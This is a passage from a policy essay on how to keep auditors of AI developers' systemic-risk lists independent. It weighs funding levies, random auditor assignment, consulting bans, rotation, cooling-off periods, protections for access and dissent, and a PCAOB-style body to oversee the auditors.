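| Business customers in sensitive sectors | They need models that work safely | A bank may not care whether teenagers grow dependent on companion apps |
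| A levy on all developers | No auditor relies on one client's goodwill | If an industry body ran the fund, it would answer to the developers |

A levy run by independent managers looks the most promising for this purpose because it could pay for a search across every type of harm. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, the fund would cost $10 million annually, which companies of this size could easily afford.

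Pooling audit fees won't keep auditors independent if developers still choose them. Duflo and colleagues point out that a factory free to choose its auditor would keep looking for a lenient one, no matter where the fee came from. The AI Office or another public body would need to assign auditors, preferably at random from those with the right skills and no serious conflicts of interest. The developer could object to an auditor with a documented conflict but not to one with a reputation for toughness.

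Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models. A draw from three candidates would not be very random, and the chosen auditor might know little about the developer's products. Assigning a lead auditor who then recruits specialists would widen the choice. An experienced auditor of hospitals or railways could lead the work and bring in METR or a similar group for technical questions.

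Regulators have interests too. A government that wants AI investment, or uses a developer's models in its own agencies, may not want auditors to report many risks. When President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the September accord, they also backed an expansion of data centres. An official who could choose the auditors could pick lenient ones, or punish a company that had fallen out of favour by sending it the harshest. Drawing auditors at random from a list published beforehand would make both much harder.

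No European or American law gives a regulator the power to assign auditors to AI developers in this way. Developers could agree to it voluntarily, but those with the weakest risk lists would have the least reason to join.

### Separating auditors from the company

A ban on selling other services to the developer directly addresses an auditor's hope of winning consulting work. It would mainly affect large consulting and accounting firms, which would have to decide whether auditing a developer was worth losing it as a consulting customer. Some would choose consulting, which would reduce the supply of auditors. A 12-month ban may also be too short, because a firm could negotiate a large contract during the audit and start work on it a year later.

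The ban should cover helping the developer compile its list of systemic risks or write its safety framework. An auditor could still point out a missing risk, but should let the developer decide how to describe and assess it.

Rotating auditors would bring in people with no attachment to earlier findings. But rotation is not enough on its own, since Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and was still thoroughly corrupt. The ten-year limit on auditing a platform is weaker, and won't force out any auditor until the 2030s. When Congress reformed financial auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out.

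The main objection to rotation is that a new auditor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better where this takes a long time. An audit of risk selection could keep the same lead organisation for three years but have new people write the separate list of risks each year. The lead would know where the records were, and the new people wouldn't be defending last year's list.

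Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Because a long ban could exclude too many of the few experts, they suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. For example, a former OpenAI engineer might explain how the company stores its usage data, while someone else judged whether the company had good reasons to drop a risk. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own.

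It would be harder to get people to accept a ban on auditors leaving to work for a developer. AI companies pay very well, and a researcher who had to wait a year before joining one might refuse to become an auditor. This is less of a problem for psychiatrists, lawyers and epidemiologists, because few of them plan a career at an AI company. If audits relied more on them, fewer people would move between auditors and developers.

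### Protecting access and disagreement

An auditor can be more candid if a bad report doesn't put its access at risk. The European Commission's Code gives some protection to outside evaluators who get free access to a model after its release. The developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, over their testing or what they publish, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. The developer also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

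But the developer selects these evaluators using criteria that it writes, and the protection doesn't cover people who read memos or interview staff. An audit contract would have to protect them too. It could guarantee access to records and employees for the full term and let the developer end the contract only for a serious breach, such as leaking confidential information. These terms would make it harder for a developer to remove an incompetent auditor, but an outside arbitrator could settle such disputes.

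The threat of lawsuits can also put pressure on auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than developers and might fear being sued over an honest report that hurt a company's share price. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. But if the protection were too broad, neither the auditor nor the developer might be liable when an audit missed something serious.

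None of these measures would help with an auditor who already agrees with the developer about which harms matter, so the audit team should include people who disagree. A team assessing a list full of catastrophic risks could include a specialist in discrimination, and a team of civil rights lawyers could include a virologist. Publishing their disagreements would stop the lead auditor from quietly overruling them. It could also produce a long list of concerns that matter mainly to one specialist, so each dissenter should have to explain how the harm they raise meets the legal definition of systemic risk.

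Disclosure is the cheapest measure and the easiest to introduce. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, already calls for evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and rules out payment that depends on results. A public register could add past employers, shareholdings and consulting work. These disclosures would inform readers of conflicts without removing them.

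### Auditing the auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee financial auditors, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB is a private non-profit organisation with legal powers to decide who may audit companies listed on the stock market, investigate poor work and impose fines.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with standards that governments would approve. It could have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. For audits of risk selection, inspectors might also compare how often firms across the industry find risks that developers missed. If one firm had found none in a dozen audits while its competitors found several a year, the inspectors would have good reason to examine its files. The firm might be lenient, or its clients might have better lists of risks.

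A body with the power to punish auditors would make careless audits riskier for them, but it wouldn't remove their incentive to please the client. That power also does little good unless someone uses it. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, yet it considered the audits so unreliable that it barely looked at them.

The watchdog could itself fall under the industry's influence, since developers and auditors would know the most about its work and care the most about its decisions. Brundage and colleagues would give many of its board seats to people from outside both groups. They also suggest funding it from several sources and letting more than one country appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls it. That might protect its independence, but governments that disagree about AI could leave it deadlocked.

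Creating the body would take legislation and probably years. Developers hiring auditors now could adopt a few of the safeguards in their contracts. The independent board committee that the White House accord calls for could choose the auditor, so that the executives who approved the list of risks would not. The company could commit to hiring the auditor for three years, publish the terms, and pay the whole fee in advance to a third party, which would release it on schedule whatever the auditor found. The company would still choose its own auditor, but would find it much harder to punish one for adding risks to the list.
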